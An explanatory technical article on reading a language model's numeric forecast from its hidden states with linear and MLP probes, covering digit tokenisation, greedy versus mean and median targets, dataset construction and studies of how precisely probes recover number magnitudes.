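# Reading a language model's numeric answer from its hidden states before it is written: linear and magnitude-factorised probes

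## How a language model writes a number, and what a probe does

A large language model is a neural network that takes text and assigns a probability to every piece of text that could come next. Software picks one piece, appends it to the text and runs the network again, repeating this many times to produce a long answer. The model writes numbers the same way, so when it forecasts 123.4, it typically writes 1, then 2, then 3, and only then the decimal point.

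By the time the 1 appears, though, the network has already turned the whole prompt into many thousands of internal values. Researchers can train a probe, a second and far smaller model, to predict from those values the number that the language model is about to write. *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression* (Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2026) does this for forecasts of time series (sequences of measurements at regular intervals), mostly with Llama-2-7B, an open seven-billion-parameter model that Meta released in 2023.

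### One token at a time

A tokeniser cuts text into tokens, which are whole words, parts of words or single characters from a fixed list called the vocabulary. Each token has an integer identifier, which the model uses to look up the vector that the network processes (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, *TokSuite*, 2025). Llama 2 has a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens. Its tokeniser splits every number into individual digits, according to the model's technical report, *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023).

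Suppose a model is given the prompt "118.2, 119.9, 121.7," with a comma at the end. The model is autoregressive, meaning that the probabilities for each new token depend on all the tokens before it. The probability that it continues with 123.4 is therefore a product of five factors. In the notation of Piskorz and colleagues, these are p(1) for the first digit, p(2 | 1) for the second, p(3 | 12) for the third, p(. | 123) for the decimal point and p(4 | 123.) for the digit after it. The bar means "given", and every factor also depends on the prompt, which the notation omits. If the factors were 0.9, 0.8, 0.5, 0.95 and 0.2, the product would be about 0.07. This is the probability that the continuation begins with 123.4, which includes numbers such as 123.45. The probability of exactly 123.4 requires a sixth factor, for the comma that ends the number. Repeating this calculation for every number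 the model could write gives its predictive distribution, which assigns a probability to each possible next value.

A model writes a number's leading digits before the text determines the number's order of magnitude. Suppose it writes one digit per token and has written "12". If it writes a comma next, the number is 12. If it writes a decimal point, the number lies between 12 and 13. If it writes another digit, the number is at least 120 and could still turn out to be 12000. *LLM-as-Jev* (2026), a study of models choosing from numbered options, includes the smallest case. Where a tokeniser splits digits, options 1 and 10 share their first token, and the next token, a closing bracket or a 0, determines which option the model has chosen.

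When a general-purpose model writes an ordinary decimal, the first digit does not determine the number's size, since a 1 could begin 1.234, 12.34 or 123.4. Other ways of writing numbers avoid this ambiguity. *Decoding-based Regression* (Song and Bahri, 2025) analyses models that write numbers between 0 and 1 digit by digit, so that each token narrows the interval containing the value. A 1 after the decimal point confines the value to between 0.1 and 0.2, and a following 2 confines it to between 0.12 and 0.13. For numbers of unrestricted size, the paper puts the sign and exponent of scientific notation before the significant digits.

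### Tokenisers that group digits

How late a number's size is determined depends on the tokeniser. Older tokenisers treated digits like letters and used byte-pair encoding, which merges the character sequences that occur together most often in a large body of text. Singh and Strouse (2024) show in *Tokenization counts* that 710 may then have its own token while 711 does not. Later tokenisers split numbers by fixed rules.

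| Rule for digits | Example | Models | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge by frequency | 42235630 becomes 422 / 35 / 630 | GPT-3 | Gruver and colleagues |
| Split every digit | 1234567 becomes 1 / 2 / 3 / 4 / 5 / 6 / 7 | Llama 2, Qwen 3, Gemma 2 | Touvron and colleagues; Altıntaş and colleagues |
| Groups of three from the left | 1234567 becomes 123 / 456 / 7 | GPT-3.5, GPT-4 | Singh and Strouse |
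| Groups of three from the right | 1234567 becomes 1 / 234 / 567 | Arcee Trinity Large | *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* |

The GPT-3 example comes from Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Zero-Shot Time Series Forecasters*, and the example of grouping from the right comes from the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026). For commercial models whose tokenisers are not public, outsiders can only count tokens. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026) did this for two of Anthropic's Claude models in September 2026 by lengthening a number one digit at a time. The token count rose at the first, fourth and seventh digits, and so on. This pattern is consistent with groups of three from the left, though a count cannot prove where the boundaries fall.

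With grouping, 123.4 takes three tokens instead of five if the decimal point has its own token, as *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) reports for the Olmo3 models. The product is then p(123) · p(. | 123) · p(4 | 123.). For whole numbers below 1,000, the model makes nearly the entire decision in one step and then only has to stop. For larger numbers, the first token still doesn't determine the number's size, since 123 may begin 123, 123.4 or 123,456. Grouping from the right helps only partly, because the length of the first token then fixes the number of digits modulo three, but the model still has to determine how many groups follow.

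Where a number is split into tokens also affects how well a model calculates. Singh and Strouse asked GPT-3.5 to add two numbers of seven to nine digits each, with eight worked examples in the prompt. It got 75.6% right with the standard grouping of digits from the left and 97.8% when commas in the numbers forced grouping from the right.

Piskorz and colleagues chose Llama-2-7B because its tokeniser encodes each digit separately. A number with more digits therefore always needs more tokens, which makes it harder to determine the number without generating it. They repeated their main experiments on four other models and state that tokenisers outside the Llama 2 family do not encode digits separately. This is doubtful for one of the four, Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini, because Altıntaş and colleagues list Phi-3's tokeniser among those that split every digit. If Phi-3.5-mini kept that tokeniser,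 the study includes two digit-splitting models rather than one.

### What the network holds at the last token

Llama-2-7B, like nearly all current language models, is a transformer. It starts with one vector per token and passes these vectors through a stack of 32 layers. Each layer updates every token's vector, partly by mixing in information from the tokens before it and partly by transforming the vector on its own. A token's vector after a given layer is its hidden state at that layer. In Llama-2-7B, each hidden state has 4,096 entries.

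Information flows only forwards through the text, so in the example prompt the hidden states at "118.2" cannot reflect the later values. Only the hidden states at the last token, the final comma, can draw on the entire series. The model predicts the next token from the comma's hidden state after the last layer. Apart from a rescaling, each vocabulary token's score is a weighted sum of that hidden state's 4,096 entries, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. This hidden state therefore determines the probabilities of the first digit by construction.

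Why should anything about the later digits be there? Training asks the model only for the next token, but two features of the set-up push it further. Even the first digit can require an estimate of the whole value: if a series is heading for somewhere near 100, a forecast of 99 starts with a 9 and a forecast of 101 with a 1, and the model cannot weigh the two digits well without something like an estimate of the value. The second reason is that later steps reuse earlier work. When the model processes the 1 it has just written, its layers read from the hidden states at the comma, so training rewards the model for storing there whatever will help with the 2, the 3 and the decimal point. (The output of the very last layer is an exception, because no later step reads it.)

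Neither argument shows that a given model does this, but there is evidence from ordinary prose. Piskorz and colleagues cite several studies, including *Future Lens* by Pal and colleagues (2023), in which hidden states carried information about tokens several places ahead.

### Probes

A probe is a small model that takes hidden states as input and predicts some quantity. The simplest kind is a linear probe. It multiplies each entry of the hidden state h by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant:

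ŷ = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w₄₀₉₆h₄₀₉₆ + b

Training finds the 4,096 weights and the constant b that bring the predictions ŷ closest to the targets. If a linear probe succeeds, the quantity lies along a single direction in the space of hidden states, and moving a hidden state in that direction raises the prediction in proportion to the distance moved.

An MLP (multilayer perceptron) probe has at least one layer of non-linear units between input and output. Each unit computes its own weighted sum of the input entries and applies a fixed non-linear function to it, and the probe's output is a weighted sum of the results. This lets the probe pick up quantities that depend on combinations of entries. Piskorz and colleagues use MLP probes. They join the final comma's hidden states from the last eight layers into one input of 32,768 entries and feed it to 512 units, which takes about 17 million weights.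 That is far fewer than the language model's seven billion, but about 500 times as many as a linear probe on the same input would have, and a probe that large can do a fair amount of calculation itself.

Either type can also be used as a classifier. It then has one output per category, such as one for each of the ten digits, and a softmax turns the outputs into probabilities.

During training the language model stays frozen: its weights do not change. The researcher runs it once over each prompt, stores the hidden states, and records a target for each. The target is a property of the model's own answer and not the true next value of the series, so a probe that faithfully reproduces a bad forecast has done its job. (Piskorz and colleagues use three such properties: the number the model writes when it takes the most probable token at every step, and the mean and the median of its possible answers.)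 An algorithm then adjusts the probe's weights in small steps to reduce a measure of error. For numerical targets the usual measure is the mean squared error, or MSE:

MSE = (1/N) · Σ (ŷᵢ − yᵢ)²

where N is the number of examples, yᵢ the target for example i and ŷᵢ the probe's prediction. Song and Bahri describe the same recipe, often a single linear layer trained on squared error, as by far the most common way to get a number out of any neural network. They add that the targets must first be scaled into a narrow range to keep training stable. The squares explain why. An error of 0.1 adds 0.01 to the sum and an error of 10 adds 100, so in a mixture of small and large numbers the large ones decide almost everything the probe learns.

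A probe with 17 million weights could memorise its training examples, which number around 14,000 in the smallest dataset in the study, so it has to be tested on examples that weren't used in training. Piskorz and colleagues train on 80% of each dataset, use 10% for checks during development, and report results on the remaining 10%. They assign examples to these parts at random. However, they cut many windows, stretches of 3 to 40 consecutive values, out of each longer series, and they don't mention keeping windows from one series in the same part. Some test prompts may therefore overlap heavily with training prompts.

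### Forecasting by continuing text

The task in these experiments comes from Gruver and colleagues, who observed that a language model can forecast a time series by continuing it as text. They rescaled the values and dropped the decimal points, and for GPT-3 they put spaces between digits to force one token per digit. Piskorz and colleagues write the series as "x₁, x₂, …, xₙ," and read the next number from the continuation. They leave the values as they are, reasoning that the original scale may help the model recognise the kind of data, so their probes must handle numbers of very different sizes.

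A language model can forecast a time series without being trained for the task. Gruver and colleagues matched or beat dedicated forecasting methods on a range of standard datasets using GPT-3 and the largest Llama 2 model, without fitting either to the data. This approach works where little data exists, and the model can use background information in plain words. Its digit-by-digit distribution can also take almost any shape, including two separate peaks, whereas many standard methods assume a single bell curve. In *Enhancing Zero-Shot Time Series Forecasting in Off-the-Shelf LLMs via Noise Injection*, Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) also keep the models entirely frozen, and argue that such models are the easiest to deploy because they need neither training data nor compute for training.

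One continuation is a single random draw from the predictive distribution and doesn't show how far other draws would fall from it, so users draw repeatedly for each forecast. Gruver and colleagues suggest about 20 samples per forecast, with the median as the point estimate, and Yin and colleagues also take the median of several. Piskorz and colleagues drew 100 samples per series to estimate their targets. A model that splits digits needs five tokens and a closing comma to write 123.4, so 100 samples mean about 600 token choices, nearly all of which require a new pass through all seven billion parameters. The error of an average falls with the square root of the number of samples, so halving it takes four times as many. A probe would need one pass over the prompt and a small additional calculation.

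Whether a probe can work depends on what the hidden states at the final comma contain. They contain the first digit, because the model is about to write it. Piskorz and colleagues ask whether they also contain the following digits, the place of the decimal point and the point at which the number ends. The model could have a fairly complete value at the comma and write it out over the next six steps, or it could work out each part only when it reaches it. A low probe error does not by itself show which is happening, because in a series that has stayed around 120, even a crude guess from the prompt will put the next value in the hundreds.

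## The three targets: greedy output, mean and median

A language model that gives some probability to many numbers has no single answer for a probe to predict. Piskorz and colleagues therefore train a separate probe for each of three targets. The greedy output is the number the model writes when it picks the most probable token at every step. The mean is the average of all the numbers the model could write, weighted by their probabilities. The median has at least half of the probability at or below it and at least half at or above it.

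These can be far apart, and none of them has to be the mode, which is the most probable number.

### A two-digit example

Suppose a model writes one digit per token and can write only four numbers: 15 with probability 0.40, 21 with 0.18, 24 with 0.20 and 28 with 0.22. The mode is 15, but the greedy output is 28. Greedy decoding picks 2 as the first digit because the three numbers that begin with 2 have a total probability of 0.60. It then picks 8, which has probability 0.22/0.60 = 0.37 after the 2, compared with 0.33 for 4 and 0.30 for 1.

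The median is the number at which the probabilities, added up from the smallest number, first reach one half. The total is 0.40 at 15 and 0.58 at 21, so the median is 21. The mean is 0.40 · 15 + 0.18 · 21 + 0.20 · 24 + 0.22 · 28 = 20.74, which the model in this example cannot write.

### Why the greedy output depends on the path

If the same model had a tokeniser with one token for every two-digit number, and the four probabilities stayed the same, greedy decoding would take a single step and pick 15. The median would still be 21 and the mean 20.74. So the greedy output depends on how the tokeniser splits numbers, while the mean and the median depend only on how probable each number is.

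The probes of Piskorz and colleagues do worst on the greedy output, and this is the explanation they suggest. They call it a by-product of decoding, and not an explicit function of the predictive distribution. That is slightly too strong. With a fixed tokeniser, the probabilities of all the numbers determine the probabilities at each step, and these determine the greedy output. But at every step the winner takes all, so a tiny change in the probabilities can produce a large change in the result. Suppose the probability of 15 rises from 0.49 to 0.51 and the other three shrink in proportion. The greedy output drops from 28 to 15, while the mean only moves from 19.88 to 19.69. A probe whose output varies smoothly with the hidden state will struggle to follow such jumps. (The median jumps here too, from 21 to 15, because the model can write nothing in between. When the possible answers lie close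 together, the median moves gradually.)

The greedy output is not always the model's most probable answer, though people often treat it that way. Trauger and Tewari (2025) show in *On Next-Token Prediction in LLMs* that, ties aside, greedy decoding finds the most probable sequence only if each token of that sequence is also the most probable next token after the ones before it. In the example, greedy decoding misses 15 because 1 is not the most probable first digit. They also prove that any method guaranteed to find the most probable sequence for every distribution needs a number of steps that grows exponentially with the sequence's length. Beam search is a common compromise that keeps several partial sequences at each step instead of one. With two, it would keep both the 1 and the 2 in the example and find 15, but it can still miss the most probable answer for longer numbers.

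### Which error each number minimises

The best single forecast depends on how the error will be measured. The mean minimises the expected squared error, and any median minimises the expected absolute error (Gneiting, 2009, *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*). If only an exact hit counts, the mode is the best choice.

The result for the mean follows from splitting the expected squared error of a forecast a into two parts:

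E[(y − a)²] = Var(y) + (a − mean)²

The variance doesn't depend on a, so the best a makes the second part zero. For the absolute error, moving the forecast up by a small step reduces the distance to every outcome above it by that step and increases the distance to every other outcome by the same amount. The expected error therefore falls as long as more than half of the probability lies above the forecast, so the best forecast is the median.

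For the two-digit example, the expected errors are:

| Forecast | Value | Expected squared error | Expected absolute error | Probability of an exact hit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mode | 15 | 59.86 | 5.74 | 0.40 |
| Greedy output | 28 | 79.62 | 7.26 | 0.22 |
| Median | 21 | 26.98 | 4.54 | 0.18 |
| Mean | 20.74 | 26.91 | 4.59 | 0 |

The greedy output has the largest error on both measures. This isn't always the case, but greedy decoding does nothing to prevent it, because no step accounts for how far apart the numbers are.

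Using the wrong measure can make a good forecaster look bad. Gneiting simulated 100,000 daily values of a volatile asset and scored several forecasters. One knew the process and gave the true mean for each day, while another ignored the data and always forecast 0.05. Their average absolute errors were 0.97 and 0.96, so the constant forecast scored slightly better. Most of the values were small and a few were very large, which puts the median at less than half the mean. Forecasting each day's median gave an average absolute error of 0.86.

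Lukasik, Narasimhan and colleagues (2024), in *Regression-aware Inference with LLMs*, apply the same reasoning to language models. They imagine a model that reads a product review and gives probability 0.3 to one star, 0.3 to three stars and 0.4 to five. The mode is five stars, but three stars, the median, has the smallest expected absolute error. Greedy decoding finds the mode here because the answer is a single token, but the mode is still a poor forecast. They tested Google's PaLM 2 models on real reviews, comparing greedy decoding with a median computed from 16 samples. Using the median reduced the average absolute error from 0.495 stars to 0.474 for the smallest model, but only from 0.294 to 0.291 for the largest. The gains generally shrank as the models grew, in some cases because larger models spread their probability over fewer answers. *Beyond Token-level Supervision* (2025), a study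 of models trained to write numbers, also treats the mean and the median as the right predictions under different error measures.

Llama-2-7B shows a larger gap on the time series of Piskorz and colleagues. For series between −1 and 1, the model's greedy output had a mean squared error of 0.0668 against the true next value, compared with 0.0555 for the mean of its samples and 0.0553 for the median. The mean should have the lowest squared error only if the model's distribution matches the real one, and its 0.0002 difference from the median is negligible anyway. The greedy output is the least useful of the three targets for forecasting, because its error is about 20% higher than the others.

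### How the researchers built the dataset

To train the probes, Piskorz and colleagues needed many prompts, each with a label, meaning the recorded value of the target. They generated the series artificially from seven families of functions:

- a sine wave
- a small sine wave on a rising line
- the sinc function, a wave that dies away from its centre
- a sine wave that grows away from its centre
- a product of two sine waves, which swells and fades
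- a wave inside a bell-shaped envelope
- uniform random numbers between −1 and 1

They evaluated each function at 120 points, stretched it horizontally by varying amounts and added Gaussian noise with a variance of 0, 0.01, 0.05 or 0.1. They then multiplied the series by a random factor between 0 and D and shifted it up or down by a random amount of at most D, where D was 1, 10, 1,000 or 10,000. The mixture of smooth and noisy series should give predictive distributions of very different widths, because a clean sine wave is easy to continue and random numbers can't be forecast.

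From each series they cut ten windows at each of twelve lengths between 3 and 40. That makes 120 windows from a series of 120 points, and 33,600 windows for each value of D. They wrote larger numbers with fewer decimals:

| D | Decimals in the prompt | Windows in the final dataset |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | about 18,000 |
| 10 | 3 | about 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 2 | about 48,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 | about 60,000 |

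When the researchers train one probe on all four ranges together, the number of decimals in a prompt alone partly indicates the order of magnitude. A prompt with four decimals comes from a series with small values, and a prompt with one decimal usually comes from a series with large ones.

The researchers pooled all the windows and selected from them again, so the final datasets differ from the original four sets of 33,600. They sorted the windows by the absolute value of the model's median answer into eight logarithmic bins between 0.001 and 10,000, and kept at most 12,000 windows per bin. Evenly spread numbers are very unbalanced in their order of magnitude. For example, 90% of the numbers between 0 and 1,000 lie between 100 and 1,000, so a classifier that always answered "hundreds" would be right 90% of the time without using the hidden states. The cap removes most of this advantage, although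 the bins for the smallest numbers remained underfilled.

For each dataset, they then kept only the windows whose greedy output, mean and median were all smaller than D in absolute value. This filter, which they describe as a way to avoid outliers, also removes ordinary windows. For example, a sine wave with an amplitude of 0.9 and a vertical shift of 0.8 peaks at 1.7. If the model correctly continues it with 1.6, the filter removes the window from the dataset for D = 1.

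### What the sampling settings do to the labels

The greedy label needs only one run of the model. The other two labels are the mean and the median of the 100 samples per window. Piskorz and colleagues drew the samples at a temperature of 1.0, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. They also used a top-p of 0.95, which changes the probabilities by keeping only the smallest set of most probable next tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 0.95.

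This trims the tails of the predictive distribution. Suppose the next value in a series is likely to be about 99, and the model gives probability 0.96 to a first digit of 9 and 0.04 to a 1. The 9 alone passes the threshold, so the 1 is discarded and no sample can be 101. Sampling each token can discard up to 5% of the probability, so a number that takes six tokens can lose up to about a quarter (1 − 0.95⁶ ≈ 0.26). The labels are therefore estimates for a trimmed distribution, which is narrower than the model's full distribution. The greedy output is unaffected because the most probable token is always kept.

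Song and Bahri point out that a model that can write numbers of any size nearly always has a tiny probability of writing an enormous one, and that a single such sample can dominate the mean. They list top-p sampling, which trims unlikely tokens, among the remedies. If ninety-nine samples are 10 and one is 1,000, the mean is (990 + 1,000)/100 = 19.9, while the median stays at 10. One outlier can also give the mean an order of magnitude that none of the samples has. With ninety-nine samples of 9 and one of 500, the mean is 13.91, although no sample is between 10 and 100.

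Top-p does not catch all of these cases. Suppose that after writing "10" the model has a 10% chance of adding a 0, then a 10% chance of adding another. At both steps the more probable alternative has a probability of only 0.90, which is below the threshold, so the 0 can still be sampled. The model then reaches 1,000 or more in one sample out of a hundred. The range filter doesn't catch this either. With D = 1,000, a mean of 19.9 is well within the limit, and the stray sample would have to be about 99,000 for the mean to reach 1,000. Moderate outliers like this probably still affect some mean labels, but they have little effect on the median labels.

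The model's output must also be a number. For Llama-2-7B, the researchers allowed only digits, the decimal point and plus and minus signs during generation. (They don't list the comma, so it is unclear how a number ended.) These characters can still form an invalid number, such as one with two decimal points, and the researchers dropped a window if any of its 100 samples was invalid. A prompt on which the model fails 1% of the time has only a 37% chance of producing 100 valid samples. The dataset therefore favours prompts on which the model almost never fails, and the probe is trained on few hidden states from prompts that confuse the model.

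For the other four models, the researchers did not restrict the tokens and kept sampling until they had 100 valid numbers. This keeps the difficult prompts, but the labels don't reflect how often the model wrote something other than a valid number.

100 samples give only an estimate of the mean and the median. The mean's standard error is a tenth of the samples' standard deviation. In the two-digit example, the standard deviation is about 5.2, so a mean label would typically differ from the true mean of 20.74 by about 0.5. The median label would be 21 about nine times out of ten. The median's standard error is about 25% larger than the mean's for a bell-shaped distribution, but smaller when there are occasional huge outliers.

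Because of this noise, even a probe that predicted the true mean perfectly would have an MSE of one hundredth of the samples' variance, or 0.0009 if their standard deviation were 0.3. The greedy labels have no such noise because greedy decoding involves no random draws, so sampling noise can't be why the greedy output is the hardest of the three to predict.

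## Linear probes for the size of a number

Most work on reading numbers from hidden states concerns numbers already in the prompt. Reading these is easier than reading a forecast because the labels are exact, with no sampling noise. This work shows how precisely a linear probe can read a number. Linear probes can also read quantities that the model derives from the prompt without writing them, such as the difference between two numbers, and properties of output that the model has not yet produced.

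### Ridge regression on the logarithm

The usual recipe is the one that Zhu, Dai and Sui used in *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly* (2024). They ran a language model over many prompts, saved the hidden state h at the last digit of each number x, and looked for the weights w and the constant b that minimise

Σ (log₂ xᵢ − w·hᵢ − b)² + λ‖w‖²

Here w·h is the weighted sum of the hidden state's entries, and ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights. Raising two to the power of the probe's output turns it back into an ordinary number.

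The formula adds a penalty on large weights to the squared error, which makes this ridge regression. The penalty is needed because the probe typically has 4,096 weights, and the training sets in these studies contain only about 4,000 to 8,000 examples. With so many weights, a probe can match its training targets using large weights that happen to cancel out on those examples but not on others. A larger λ pulls the weights towards zero and the predictions towards the average.

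Unlike an MLP probe, a ridge probe needs no gradual training. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025), a study of how models represent words, gives the solution as a single formula:

w = (HᵀH + λI)⁻¹Hᵀy

H has one hidden state per row, y holds the targets and I is the identity matrix. If the probe includes a constant b, the formula applies after subtracting the averages from H and y. Zhu and colleagues fixed λ at 0.1. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) instead chooses it from twenty values between 0.01 and 1,000 by leave-one-out cross-validation, which measures how well a probe fitted to all the other training examples predicts each one.

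The researcher also has to choose which layer to probe. Researchers commonly fit a separate probe at every layer, pick the one that does best on a validation set, and report its error on a separate test set. Using the test set to pick the layer would make the error look too small.

The logarithm stops the largest numbers from dominating the squared error. Zhu and colleagues used numbers of 2 to 10 digits, so the targets run from about 3 to 33 on the log₂ scale. An error of 0.1 on this scale puts the reading off by about 7%, whether the number is 50 or 5 billion. However, zero and negative numbers have no logarithm, which is a drawback compared with predicting the order of magnitude and the scaled value separately.

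Some evidence also suggests that models themselves space numbers roughly logarithmically. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026) measured the distances between the hidden states for different numbers. Differences in log-magnitude explained 55–63% of the variation in these distances, and differences in digit count explained 8–15%. The paper cites Zhu and colleagues as evidence for an ordinary linear scale, but they used log₂ throughout. In their title, "linearly" means that a weighted sum of the hidden state gives the logarithm.

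### How precisely a probe reads a number in the prompt

Zhu and colleagues built 9,000 addition questions, 1,000 for each length from 2 to 10 digits, and gave them to Llama-2-7B, Llama-2-13B and Mistral-7B. Their probes had a very high R² at every layer, even the first. R² is the share of the variance in the targets that the predictions account for, so an R² of 1 means perfect predictions and 0 means predictions no better than always guessing the average.

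This is less impressive than it sounds, because a probe that used only the number of digits and predicted the average logarithm for that length would already have an R² of about 0.99 on these numbers. The probe on the first layer of Llama-2-7B seems to do roughly this, giving nearly the same reading for numbers of the same length. By layer 10 the readings follow the actual values closely, and in the late layers they become noisier again.

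A stricter measure is how often the reading falls within 1% of the true number, which was less than 50% of the time at every layer. The 13B model did no better than the 7B model, while Mistral-7B did better than both. An MLP probe with 256 units was not clearly better than the linear one, and a probe trained on random numbers of the same length did worse, so the probe isn't just flexible enough to fit noise.

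Other work suggests why a linear reading is imprecise. *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (2025) studied number embeddings, the vectors a model looks up for number tokens before the first layer. A probe built from sine waves consistently beat both a linear probe and one that used the logarithm. A model can store a value exactly as positions on several waves of different lengths, without the value lying along any single direction. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2026) reports nearly the same wave structure in different model families. Hidden states in the middle layers may be organised differently from embeddings, so these results don't contradict the finding that a linear probe recovers a number's approximate size.

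Precision also depends on how the numbers are written. Davies, Nzoyem Ngueguin and colleagues (2026) report in *Language Models Do Not Embed Numbers Continuously* that linear models reconstruct numbers from embeddings with an R² of at least 0.95, but do worse when the numbers have more decimal places or mix positive and negative values. The time series of Piskorz and colleagues have both features.

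*LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (Yuchi, Du and Eisner, 2026) studied seven open models with seven or eight billion parameters. The researchers wrote questions comparing a number in scientific notation with one in ordinary notation, such as "Which is larger, 5.7 × 10² or 580?" They trained ridge probes with λ = 1 on the hidden states at the end of each number. For real text, they took 5,000 numbers from scientific papers.

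The probe on Mistral-7B's best layer had a median relative error of about 2.3% on the artificial questions and 19.06% on the papers. The R² was above 0.998 on the questions but only 0.51 on the papers. The errors on the papers must be very uneven. If they followed a bell curve with a median of 19%, an R² of 0.51 would mean that most of the numbers were within a factor of about 1.5 of a typical value, and numbers in scientific papers vary far more than that. The probe probably predicts many numbers fairly well and a minority badly. Yuchi and colleagues suggest that numbers with different roles in a text may lie along different directions, which a single linear probe can't capture.

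Even the 2.3% error depends on a narrow setting. A probe trained only on ordinary notation had an R² of 0.56 on scientific notation, and one trained only on scientific notation had an R² of 0.34 on ordinary notation. A probe trained on both worked well on both, so at least one direction works for both notations, but training on only one notation doesn't find it. Yuchi and colleagues attribute the low error to overfitting to very specific prompt formats.

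### What the errors mean in digits

A median error of 2.3% means that half the readings of 570 fall between about 557 and 583. The number 580 is only 1.8% larger than 570, so a single reading isn't enough to distinguish them. The first digit is usually right, the second is often off by one, and the third is mostly noise. With a median error of 19%, half the readings of 570 fall between 479 and 679, and even the first digit is uncertain.

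Rounding recovers all three digits only if the error is below 0.5, which is about 0.09% of 570 and about 25 times smaller than 2.3%. A linear probe for size can therefore give a rough value but can't replace the number the model would write. Reading the digits directly with linear probes doesn't solve this either, because such probes performed poorly on three-digit arithmetic answers in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025).

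Comparing two numbers shows the same limit. Yuchi and colleagues read both numbers in each question and checked which reading was larger. The comparison became less reliable when the numbers differed by less than a factor of two, and was no better than chance below about 15%. A typical error of 2.3% would suggest better results, but that figure is the median for one model's best layer. Larger errors in other models, or in the worse half of the readings, may explain the difference.

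### When the probe beats the model's own answer

A different kind of probe handled close comparisons better. Yuchi and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the hidden state at the end of the prompt to predict which number is larger. It was 93–99% accurate in all seven models, although the models themselves answered correctly only 50–70% of the time.

The table shows the percentage of correct comparisons on 1,600 test questions. "Fine-tuned" means the researchers trained the language model further on comparison questions.

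| Model | Model's answer, one example in the prompt | Linear classifier | Model's answer, fine-tuned | Model's answer, fine-tuned with the probe's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 57.81 | 95.62 | 86.69 | 89.69 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 64.19 | 97.38 | 84.06 | 95.19 |
| Llama-2-7B | 50.81 | 98.44 | 94.44 | 94.56 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 55.06 | 94.81 | 96.44 | 95.81 |
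| Mistral-7B | 50.00 | 96.44 | 95.69 | 99.31 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 53.44 | 93.50 | 87.75 | 90.25 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.00 | 98.88 | 96.19 | 99.00 |

The gap between the first two columns of figures is striking, but the comparison isn't quite fair. The classifier learned from 8,000 labelled questions, while the model saw a single example. Llama-2-7B seems to have copied the form of that example. When the right answer in the example was the second number, it always picked the second number, and when the researchers swapped the two, it always picked the first. More examples in the prompt helped every model, though all of them still struggled when the numbers were close. After fine-tuning on the same training questions, the models averaged 91.6%, compared with 96.4% for the classifiers. So most of the gap reflects a lack of training on the task. (Two larger OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, answered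 more than 92% correctly with one example, but their hidden states aren't public and no one outside the company can probe them.)

The last column shows what happened when the researchers added the classifier's error to the fine-tuning objective:

total loss = language-model loss + 0.02 · classifier loss

This pushes the model to make the comparison easy to read from its hidden states. The average rose from 91.61% with ordinary fine-tuning to 94.83%, although the paper's abstract describes this 3.22-percentage-point gain as being over the base models. The effect varied a lot between models. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B gained 11 points, Llama-2-7B gained the equivalent of two questions out of 1,600, and Llama-3.1 got slightly worse.

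Yuchi and colleagues conclude that better internal knowledge leads to better answers. The experiment only partly supports this, because the added loss trains the model on the same comparison it has to output. Adding the loss from the probe that reads each number's size did not help, perhaps because that probe was already very accurate on this dataset.

### Quantities the model derives but doesn't write

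A forecast usually depends on how a series has been changing as well as its latest value. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Structure-Aware Numerical Reasoning in LLaMA 3.1-8B* (Chowdhury, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a linear probe can read the change from one number to the next. The study uses Llama 3.1 8B because that model's tokeniser gives each whole number from 0 to 999 its own token.

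Each prompt contained 29 numbers separated by commas. The steps between them were nonzero whole numbers between −9 and 9. From about the middle of the sequence, the same steps repeated in the same order. The numbers never repeated, so the model couldn't find the next one by copying. In one example, the model must predict the number after 444 and 450. The latest step is +6, and earlier in the sequence a step of +6 was followed by −8, so the right answer is 442.

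Over 10,000 sequences, the model's predictions had an R² of 0.9958 and an average absolute error of 4.27. Neither figure shows that the model found the pattern, because if the steps are equally common, repeating the last number would give an average error of 5 and probably a higher R². The model presumably got many sequences exactly right and a few badly wrong.

The researchers fitted a linear probe to predict the step from hidden states at the earlier number whose step the model needs (in the example, the number reached by the −8). They used 4,500 sequences for fitting and 500 for testing. The R² was above 0.8 from about layer 7 onwards, although the step appears nowhere in the prompt. The last number in the sequence was also readable at its own position, but progressively less so in deeper layers.

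Chowdhury and colleagues fitted the probe's 4,096 weights to 4,500 examples without a ridge penalty. If the hidden states were normally distributed, a probe fitted this way would have about eleven times the squared error of the best possible linear probe on new examples. The best probe's R² could therefore be well above 0.8. They also fitted control probes to predict the step from the hidden state at the last number's position, and these had a negative R². A figure caption describes the controls differently, as probes trained on shuffled labels. The negative R² isn't surprising, because overfitting would push R² below zero if the hidden states held no information about the target.

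If the hidden state carries both the current number and the previous one, a linear probe can compute their difference even if the model never did. To test whether the model uses this step, the researchers ran the model on a sequence consisting only of 100s and transplanted hidden states from a normal sequence into that run, along with the signals that direct the final comma's attention to earlier tokens. Starting around layer 14, replacing the hidden states at the position where the probe had read the step clearly raised the probability of 100 plus the normal sequence's step. This is better evidence that the model uses the step than the probe alone, though it comes from 100 sequences that the model had predicted exactly.

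The relation between two numbers in a question is another derived quantity. Yuchi and colleagues trained a probe to read log₂(a/b) at the end of the prompt, and this probe compared the numbers more accurately than separate readings of a and b. In *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025) asked Llama-3.1-8B how similar two numbers are. They used a linear probe to predict the distance between the numbers on a logarithmic scale, and its predictions had a correlation of 0.917 with the true distance.

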